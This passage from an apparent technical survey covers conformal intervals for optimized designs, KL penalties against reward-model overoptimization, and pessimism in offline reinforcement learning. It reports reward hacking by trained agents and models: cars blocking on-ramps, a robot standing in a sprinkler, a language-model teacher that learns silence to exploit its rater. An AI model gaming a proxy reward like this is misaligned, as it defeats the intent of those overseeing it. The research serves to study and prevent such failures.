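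Conformal prediction puts an interval around a design's predicted value but does not restrict which design is chosen. In its simplest form, an analyst holds back 99 measured designs from training, computes the size of the model's error on each, and extends the interval by the 90th smallest error on either side of the prediction. If a new design comes from the same source as those 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The interval therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value, however bad the model is.

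Optimized designs don't come from the same source as the held-back designs, so their errors tend to be larger. If the analyst knows how much more often the search produces each design than the original source did, the held-back errors can be weighted by that ratio. The new design is weighted too, and its unknown error is treated as infinite. With 99 held-back designs of weight 1, a new design with a weight of up to 11 still has a finite 90% interval. Above 11, it makes up more than a tenth of the total weight and the interval becomes infinitely wide, which is a useful warning that the data can't bound the design's error.

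In design, the search itself depends on the training data, so weighting for two fixed sources is no longer enough. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extends the method to this case. The weights depend on how likely the search would have been to choose each training design if that design had been missing from the data and the new one had been there instead. In general, this requires retraining the model many times. The intervals have the intended coverage for any regression model and any amount of data, and a randomized version makes the coverage exactly 90% instead of at least 90%.

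The guarantee assumes that the relation between a design and its result is the same for new designs as for old ones. That assumption would fail, for example, if the laboratory changed its measuring equipment. The analyst also needs to know the probability of each design under both the original source and the search. This requirement suits a method like CbAS, which draws designs from a known distribution. A solver that always returns the design with the highest prediction gives every other design a probability of zero, so the weighted interval will usually be infinite.

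The 90% coverage is also an average over repeated datasets and designs. A laboratory might draw 100 designs, compute an interval for each and build only the one with the most promising interval. The weights don't account for this extra selection, so the chance that the chosen design's true value lies in its interval may be well below 90%.

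## Does closeness to a trusted policy hold against a strong optimizer?

Training a language model on a learned reward raises the same problem as the designs in the previous section. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and training can push the language model toward answers unlike any in those pairs. The usual safeguard is the penalty, mentioned earlier, for departing from a fixed reference policy.

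### The penalty and the policy it produces

For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where y is an answer drawn from π, r is its predicted reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference is often the same model at an earlier stage, when it had only learned to imitate written examples. Programs usually estimate the penalty token by token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains.

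The best policy under this rule has an exact formula:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ).

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats KL-regularized RL as a kind of Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. As with any finite KL limit, the policy can't produce outputs to which the reference gives zero probability. But language models give almost any string of tokens some probability, so a high enough reward can make even a very unlikely string likely.

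Suppose the reference policy gives an odd answer one time in a million, and the reward model rates it 20 points above all the others. With β = 1, the best policy gives the odd answer 99.8% of the time. With β = 2, it gives that answer only 2% of the time. The odd answer appears more than half the time once its lead exceeds about 13.8β, where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. The penalty therefore protects against a rare bad answer only if the reward model overrates it by less than that.

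### True reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called its score the gold reward and used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimized answers against the proxies, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

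The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimization. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

R = d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and R = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

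where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this extended the range from about 6 to 10 nats, the unit of KL divergence when one uses natural logarithms.

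In these experiments, runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward at a given distance but no higher gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider. A stronger penalty only made a run settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against distance, much like stopping training sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method may be wrong for another.

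*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The formula that described the reinforcement learning results also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much KL divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. The most a policy can do is pick the best relevant answer in the data, and the highest of many normal draws grows very slowly with their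 number. With a KL budget of K, the average gain in true reward is therefore at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

If pM is 1,000, a budget above 7.6 nats adds nothing, and the gain is at most 3.9σ. A thousand times as much data raises these limits only to 14.5 nats and 5.4σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of ln M, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Growth proportional to ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training a new one, so the tests don't cover any effects of training.

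### Rare answers with enormous scores

The smooth curves in these experiments suggest that a small KL divergence at least keeps the damage small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that whether it does depends on how often the reward model makes huge errors. They treat the measured reward as an answer's true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

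Suppose the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, exceeding t with probability 1/t³. A new policy copies the reference, except that it raises the probability of answers with errors above t to p. Its average measured reward rises by at least about pt. Its KL divergence from the reference is about p ln(pt³) − p, which is small when p is small and grows only logarithmically with t.

| Threshold t | Probability under the reference | Probability p under the new policy | Gain in measured reward, at least | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
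|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 10 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.034 | 10¹² |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.005 | 10¹⁹ |

When the error in the estimated reward has a heavy tail, a policy's gain in estimated reward can go to infinity while its KL divergence from the trusted policy goes to zero. If the overrated answers are otherwise ordinary, the true value doesn't improve. With a light tail, a large gain from error requires a much larger KL divergence. For example, if the error exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, any policy that raises the average error by 10 has a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

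Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Independence is a strong condition. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only in answers of middling quality. Selecting harder for measured reward then produces middling answers with large errors and hardly ever an excellent one.

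To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal for the smaller model and were ambiguous for the larger one. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's scores also looked light-tailed. The researchers then searched for strings with very high scores. If a policy used the highest-scoring string from this search in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would be about 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This suggests that these models were far from the catastrophic case, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

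That leaves Gao and colleagues' curves unexplained, because light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't make the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and that answers which exploit the reward model also tend to be worse. They also point out that capping the reward can rule out the catastrophic case. But a cap can create a new error where extreme outcomes matter. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, gets the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap.

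The last column of the table shows another remedy, a penalty based on chi-squared divergence. Conservative Q-learning in effect subtracts the same penalty from the reward, but measures it against the behavior policy instead of the reference policy. The penalty grows with the ratio of an answer's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the reference policy, while KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. Making a one-in-a-billion answer common therefore incurs a very large penalty.

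Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limits on chi-squared divergence and a wider family of related measures, the Rényi divergences, bound the gain in measured reward for many heavy-tailed distributions. To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps the ranking of answers but makes the tail heavier. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties it generally rose and leveled off. Training with a KL penalty can therefore lead to the kind of failure that Kwa and colleagues only proved to exist, at least when someone makes the tail heavy on purpose. The theorem limits how far the measured reward can rise but doesn't guarantee that the true reward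 rises too.

### Limiting situations as well as actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do give a guarantee about the true reward. They assume only that the measured and true rewards have a correlation of r > 0 over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Then, for any new policy that stays within the reference policy's support,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) [ gain in measured reward − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ],

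with both gains counted in standard deviations under the reference policy. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancies, meaning how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action.

Suppose r = 0.8 and the measured reward has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The guarantee is hard to use when the correlation is weak. The measured gain can never exceed the square root of χ², and with r = 0.3 it must reach 95% of that maximum before the bound guarantees any increase in the true reward.

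Occupancy matters because small changes in action can add up to large changes in the states a policy reaches, as the section on offline reinforcement learning showed. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the measured reward was higher when less money was spent on insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each decision, keep its actions close to the reference policy's, and still drive the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no measure of distance between actions can provide a general guarantee about the true reward.

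They compared the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the measured reward is average speed, and without a penalty the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. In the pandemic simulation, the measured reward leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In a small grid world, a robot that is supposed to water tomatoes can instead stand in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes appear watered. The other two are the insulin task and a language model trained on a learned reward. To estimate occupancy, they trained a second network to tell the two policies' situations and actions apart.

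The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
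| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented most of the damage. With insulin, only the occupancy penalties improved on the reference policy, and they came close to training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, all the penalties in the table missed most of the possible improvement. Choosing between KL and chi-squared mattered less than choosing between actions and occupancy, and for the language model the difference was within the variation between runs. The researchers picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer normally can't do. But chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which should make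 them easier to set.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, action penalties and occupancy penalties are equivalent. They differ once a model holds long conversations or uses tools, because its actions then change the situations it faces later.

### When the reference only imitates the trusted policy

So far we have assumed that the reference policy is trustworthy. In practice it is usually a model trained to predict what people write or do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model can give little protection against a capable optimizer.

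Part of the reason is that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never takes action X, while the imitator and the new policy both take it 1% of the time. The new policy's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01, but the new policy's divergence from the person is infinite. Training an imitator keeps the person's divergence from the imitator small, but the imitator can still give some probability to actions the person would never take.

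A careful imitator can't know how the person would act in new situations, so it has to give some probability to actions the person might never take. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person's behavior and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−n), where n is the hypothesis's length in bits. Their Theorem 1 shows that once some simple event happens for the first time, there is a policy that from then on gets almost the highest possible reward while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays small, even if the trusted people would never act that way.

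The proof builds a twin for each hypothesis about the person. The twin makes the same predictions as the original until the event, then predicts that the person will maximize the reward. It is only slightly longer than the original, because it adds only descriptions of the reward, the event, and a number that sets the target reward, plus some fixed planning code. Since the event has never happened, earlier data fits both equally well. If the addition takes 20 bits, the twins have about a millionth of the originals' weight. A policy that acts as the twins predict then has a total KL divergence of at most about 14 nats, however long it runs.

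More data helps very little. As data accumulates, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened can become more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Aouad and colleagues reach a milder conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the data.

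Replacing KL divergence with total variation would make the problem worse. Under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximize the reward become more probable, even if the reference is the trusted person rather than an imitator.

### A silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open language model they used as both the reference policy and the starting point for training. The trained agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, the agent got a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The policy's design prevented the agent from exceeding a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

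When allowed to diverge from the original model by 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the program that rated the replies gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the 20 nats. After that, silence was the most likely continuation, so staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. An automatic judge preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

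A policy that always does something the reference does once in about 22,000 times has a divergence of 10 nats from the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was farther from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. When they made the conversations longer but kept the same limit on total divergence, silence became no less frequent, and with a limit of 20 nats it became more frequent. The total divergence over a conversation therefore matters more than the average per token.

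### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen and others had described in earlier work. It keeps all the hypotheses about the person that are still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Whatever probability is left over, it uses to ask a human for help. Here is an example with three equally plausible hypotheses:

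| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Ordinary average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.3 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over the hypotheses and so leaves C possible, while the pessimistic imitator rules it out. As long as the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first divergence also limits the second.

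This protection requires a human who can answer. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubed probabilities of asking the human, summed over all steps, are finite, so requests eventually become rare. There can still be many requests, because a probability that falls as 1/√t, where t counts the steps, satisfies the condition and produces about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, or even a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models as a possible first step, but they hesitate to recommend it where catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble may lack a crucial hypothesis. They also accept that staying this close to human behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

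### Do these arguments apply to real training?

The ideal imitator in Theorem 1 is impossible to compute, and real networks can fail in the opposite way. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts in simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. Away from the experts' data, the networks became more certain of their predictions. A KL penalty then pulled the new policy strongly toward poor guesses, which made training slow and unstable. An imitator that is confident in the wrong action therefore restricts the optimizer without making it safe. Rudner and colleagues fixed the training problem with an imitator that becomes less certain in unfamiliar situations. This helps a robot learn, but it also gives the optimizer more freedom in those situations, and Theorem 1 relies on that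 same uncertainty.

A limit of 20 nats is only about 29 bits, while code for planning and belief updating probably takes hundreds of bits in any ordinary programming language. So the theorem alone doesn't show that such a tight limit would fail. But the limit can be much larger in long tasks. An agent allowed to diverge by 0.01 nats per token can diverge by 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens.

Both impossibility results show only that a bad policy exists within the limit, and training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues note that many policies score well under a KL penalty, and which one emerges depends on the training process. They think the catastrophic outcome is more likely if developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. Once the measured reward is very large, a policy under a cap gains more by making its exploits more extreme than by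 improving its ordinary answers.

The silent teacher is evidence that training can find a simple, unwanted policy within a tight budget. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem relies on reward-maximizing behavior having a short description, but maximizing the reward isn't what makes silence simple. In 2024, they considered both the model and the training too weak to show the predicted failure in full, and the behavior they found was bad but not catastrophic.

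A policy can also stay close to a trusted one and still follow a bad plan. In the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one participant suggests that the penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence, so it prevents gibberish but still lets a model write well-formed paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating. A commenter on the forum version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes looking at summaries of what a policy does, which might seem strange even when each token is plausible. Nobody in the exchange had tested this idea.

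### Moving the reference or repairing the reward

Some recent work keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the current policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this works better than a fixed penalty. The formula for the best policy implies that i rounds with penalty strength β lead to the same final policy as one round with strength β/i, provided each round reaches its optimum. Yet resetting the reference also beat a schedule that weakened the penalty to β/i in round i. The researchers attribute this to each reset keeping the policy near answers where the reward model was reliable in the previous round. But nothing then ties the policy to the original reference, so the method shares the weakness of a moving trust region.

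Others have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a faulty reward can push the policy but leaves the fault in place. The paper favors correcting the reward first, and cites successful large-scale training of reasoning models without a KL term.

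*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give low scores to answers it might otherwise overrate. With an ordinary reward model, removing the KL penalty made the policy much worse. With the pessimistic one, the policy won 41% of comparisons without the penalty, at a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, and 36% with the penalty, at a divergence of 12. Distance from the reference policy is therefore a poor measure of harm when the reward model remains reliable farther from it.

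In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes almost any fixed objective based only on outcomes does worse than one that acts at random. To avoid this through the objective alone, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This is a reason to keep some limit on optimization even with a better reward model, though it doesn't show that KL divergence is the right thing to limit.

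## How much performance is given up by staying inside?

An optimizer that stays near its data may miss a better solution farther away. The design tests described earlier measured this loss in a few problems where the true values were known. When the data come from a random process, statistical methods can also put an upper bound on the loss in advance.

Suppose a company has tried three options, and each trial gave a reward between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, an option's true mean reward lies within √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ) of its average over n trials with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, this margin is 1.36/√n.

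| Option | Trials | Average | Margin | Lower bound | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| B | 25 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| C | 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Someone who picks the highest average chooses C and gets 0.30. A pessimist picks the highest lower bound, which is A's, and gets 0.70. That is 0.40 more than C gives, but 0.15 less than B would have given.

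### The loss is at most the uncertainty about the best option

Write R(a) for the true mean of option a, L(a) for its lower bound, a\* for the best option and â for the one with the highest lower bound. If the lower bounds hold, then R(â) ≥ L(â), and L(â) ≥ L(a\*) because of how we chose â. Therefore

R(a\*) − R(â) ≤ R(a\*) − L(a\*).

The loss is at most the amount by which the lower bound understates the best option's value. Here that limit is 0.27, and the actual loss is 0.15. C's large margin doesn't affect the limit, which depends only on uncertainty about the best option. The inequality also holds with any other option in place of a\*, so the choice can't be more than 0.014 worse than A. All three lower bounds hold together with a probability of at least 92.5%.

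Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this argument to sequences of decisions. They show that a learned policy can lose reward through errors on its own path or errors on the best policy's path. Errors on its own path tend to be overestimates, because the policy chose that path for its high predictions. Pessimism removes this part of the loss. If the learner lowers each estimate by a penalty Γ(s, a) that is at least as large as the estimate's error, then

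loss ≤ 2 Σ E\*[ Γ(s, a) ],

where the sum runs over the steps and E\* is the average over the situations and actions that the best policy reaches. The factor of 2 allows for an estimate that was already too low by Γ before the learner subtracted the penalty. If there are few enough situations to count visits, Γ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. Bad actions can fill most of the log without adding to this bound.

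### Coverage coefficients

In large problems nearly every situation is new, so counting visits doesn't work. Theorists instead compare how often a policy and the data visit each combination of situation and action. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C_π = max d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a),

where d_π(s, a) is the share of the policy's visits (discounted, as before) that go to situation s and action a, and d_D(s, a) is that combination's share of the data. The lowest possible value is 1. If the policy does something that the data never contain, the coefficient is infinite. For policies that always pick A, B or C in the example, it is 1.003, 401 and 5,014. Dividing the 10,027 records by 401 gives 25, the number of trials of B.

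Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, review the resulting guarantees. A suitable pessimistic learner finds a policy π̂ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ c · V/(1 − γ) · √( C_π ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

Here J is the expected total reward, V its largest possible value, γ the discount, n the number of records and c a constant. |F| and |Π| are the numbers of value functions and policies the learner considers. The comparison policy π can be any policy that meets the conditions below, so the learner competes with every policy the data cover well. A policy with a coefficient of 4 needs four times as much data as one with a coefficient of 1 for the same guarantee.

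Without pessimism, the formula contains the largest coefficient of any policy under consideration. Suppose each of 20 decisions has two options, and every sequence of choices leads somewhere different. Then there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible paths. However someone collects the data, at least one path has a coefficient of a million or more.

The guarantee is too weak to use as a numerical estimate. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, V is 100 and V/(1 − γ) is 10,000. Even if c and the logarithm were both 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would take 100 million records for a perfectly covered policy. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, note that actual performance is often far better than such bounds indicate. The theory is more useful for showing which data matter.

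### What the guarantee assumes

The records must come from the environment in which the policy will act. The set of value functions F must also contain the true value function of every policy considered, a condition called realizability. A further condition, completeness, requires that the expected training target computed from any function in F also be in F, at least when the comparison policy chooses the next action. The target is the immediate reward plus the value that the function assigns to the next situation. A larger network makes realizability easier to satisfy but can break completeness, because each added function brings a new target that the network must also represent.

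Jin and colleagues meet these conditions by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow general function classes. Their method keeps every value function that is roughly consistent with the data and judges a policy by the lowest starting value any of them gives it. This is less cautious than penalizing each step separately. Xie and colleagues warn that too much pessimism can be as harmful as too little, because it hides good policies. The basic version of their method compares all policies one by one, which is impossible in practice. According to Jiang and Xie, the usual adaptations of these algorithms to deep networks break the guarantees.

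*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) collects results under weaker assumptions. If values are linear in d features and the data cover every feature direction, ordinary regression works well. But offline reinforcement learning may still need a number of samples that grows as (d/2)^H, where H is the number of decisions, because errors compound from step to step. For 20 features and 10 decisions, (d/2)^H is 10 billion.

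Even data that cover every policy may not be enough without completeness, because they can include situations that no policy would reach. Che's example is a cleaning robot that someone placed on a shelf while recording data. The learner has no way to filter out these irrelevant records, so they distort its estimates. Recording complete runs of a real policy removes this particular obstacle.

### The loss that no method avoids

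No method, including pessimism, can remove uncertainty about the best policy. Jin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a problem and a dataset on which its expected loss is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Their method matches this limit up to a factor that depends on the number of features and steps.

For example, suppose A is known to succeed 70% of the time, and B, which has been tried 25 times, succeeds either 65% or 75% of the time. The best rule is to choose B if it succeeded at least 18 times. This rule wrongly chooses B 31% of the time if B's true rate is 65%, and wrongly rejects it 27% of the time if the rate is 75%. No other rule makes these two error rates add up to less, so every rule is wrong at least 29% of the time in one of the two cases.

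Yin and Wang found a limit that depends on the particular problem. Apart from constants and logarithms, the loss is

Σ d\*(s, a) σ(s, a) / √( n d_D(s, a) ),

summed over all steps, situations and actions. Here d\* is the probability that the best policy reaches situation s at that step and takes action a, d_D is the same probability for the behavior policy, n is the number of recorded runs, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward plus the value of the next situation. Consider a step that the best policy always takes, with σ = 0.5, in a log of 10,000 runs. It adds 0.005 to the loss if all the recorded runs take it and 0.05 if only 1% do. A step with a certain outcome adds nothing to this leading term, so rare actions are cheap to evaluate when their results don't vary.

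If the data never contain an action that the best policy takes, that policy's coverage coefficient is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies to it. The learner still competes with every policy the data cover. Xie and colleagues also bound the extra loss from a comparison policy's visits outside the data. The bound depends on how much the plausible value functions disagree there, and is zero if they all agree.

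When they disagree, the loss can be almost anything. In the fertilizer example, the same two measurements were consistent with a loss of 4 or 63.

### Beating every recorded run

An optimizer that stays within the data can still outperform every run in it. Suppose a courier's route has 20 legs, and on each leg one of two roads is a minute faster. Past couriers chose at random. In a log of 200 runs, the average run saves 10 minutes and the best probably saves about 16. But each road on each leg appears about 100 times, so a learner can identify the faster one unless travel times vary a lot. It can then take the faster road on every leg and save all 20 minutes. The coverage coefficient of this route is only 2, although just one random run in a million would follow it exactly.

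Joining works because every run passes through the same points between legs. It can fail if the log leaves out something that carries over from one leg to the next. For example, if the faster roads drain the van's battery and nobody recorded the charge, the van may run out of charge on the joined route.

Che writes that no offline algorithm can outperform the behaviors in the data. The argument assumes only realizability, so one policy's results give no information about another's. The courier's runs, however, are connected at known points, and Jin and colleagues explain how a pessimistic learner in such problems can beat the policy that produced its data.

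Benchmarks give less direct evidence. *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists scores on six D4RL logs of simulated robots. Three of the logs come from training a half-skilled policy, and the other three mix half-skilled and expert runs.

| Method | Total, logs without experts | Total, logs with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all runs | 80.7 | 215.2 |
| Imitate the best 10% of runs | 179.0 | 312.8 |
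| CQL | 217.7 | 305.8 |

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored 22% higher than imitation of the best runs when the data contained no expert runs, and 2% lower when it did. This is consistent with CQL combining parts of different runs, but CQL could also have found better actions in other ways. The AntMaze logs are a stricter test of combining runs because they contain no complete optimal run, and several offline methods do well on them.

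### When the data vary more in some situations than in others

Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many different ways, some of them bad. A good policy should copy drivers closely at the light and choose freely among the drivers' actions at the merge. Singh and colleagues argue that distribution constraints lose the most performance on such uneven data, because they constrain the policy equally strongly in every situation.

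The researchers built a maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms. The recorded policy always moved toward the goal in the hallways but usually moved away from it in the rooms. CQL failed at every constraint strength they tried, and so did AWR, which imitates the log but gives more weight to actions with better results. With a strong constraint the policies wandered around the rooms, and with a weak one they hit the hallway walls. A method that approximates a support constraint reached the goal 80% of the time.

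A calculation with CQL's penalty (described in the section on offline reinforcement learning) shows the conflict. Suppose in a room the good action makes up 5% of the log and is worth 1 more than the alternative. In a hallway, the estimated behavior policy gives a 1% probability to an action that hits the wall, and the value function wrongly rates this action 10 higher than the safe one. The table shows how often the best policy under each rule takes these actions.

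| Rule | Good action in the room | Wall-hitting action in the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| CQL penalty, α = 0.025 | 100% | 100% |
| CQL penalty, α = 0.1 | 29% | 51% |
| CQL penalty, α = 1 | 7% | 6% |
| Support threshold of 2% | 100% | 0% |

No value of α works in both places. Singh and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure how much a policy's distance from the data varies between situations, giving more weight to situations with few records. The more this distance varies, the stronger the constraint must be for a given level of safety, and the less the policy can improve on the recorded one, even with the best constraint strength.

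Ordinary CQL raises the values of recorded actions, including common bad ones. ReDS, a modification of CQL, corrects this by training a second policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out badly. It then lowers the values of the actions this policy picks. As a result, common bad actions lose their advantage over rare good ones, while actions outside the data still get low values.

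The next table gives success rates, in percent, on new logs. Unevenness measures how much a trained policy's distance from the data varies across situations, as a standard deviation. The researchers report one unevenness figure for each kind of maze log, and it is only 2 for the standard AntMaze logs.

| Task | Unevenness | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy log | 18 | 55 | 73 |
| Large maze, noisy log | 18 | 42 | 53 |
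| Medium maze, biased log | 9 | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, biased log | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | 49 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Robot arm, easy sorting | 8 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Robot arm, hard sorting | 60 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

ReDS gained between 9 and 18 points on the four tasks with the most uneven data, but gained almost nothing or lost points on the other three. The recorded policy for pick and place succeeded only 4% of the time. Both methods improved on it, but 15% is still a poor result. Singh and colleagues designed these logs to show the problem, and real logs may be less uneven. BEAR and EDAC, two older methods that they class as support constraints, scored zero on all four mazes, so a method of this kind can still fail completely.

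Later work supports the diagnosis. The grid that Gao and colleagues built in 2025 is uneven in the same way, and a KL penalty failed there too. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise between support constraints, which need a model of the behavior policy, and methods that use only recorded actions, which can't generalize beyond them. It permits actions near the recorded ones and varies the strictness of the constraint from point to point.

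### Choosing the strength of the constraint

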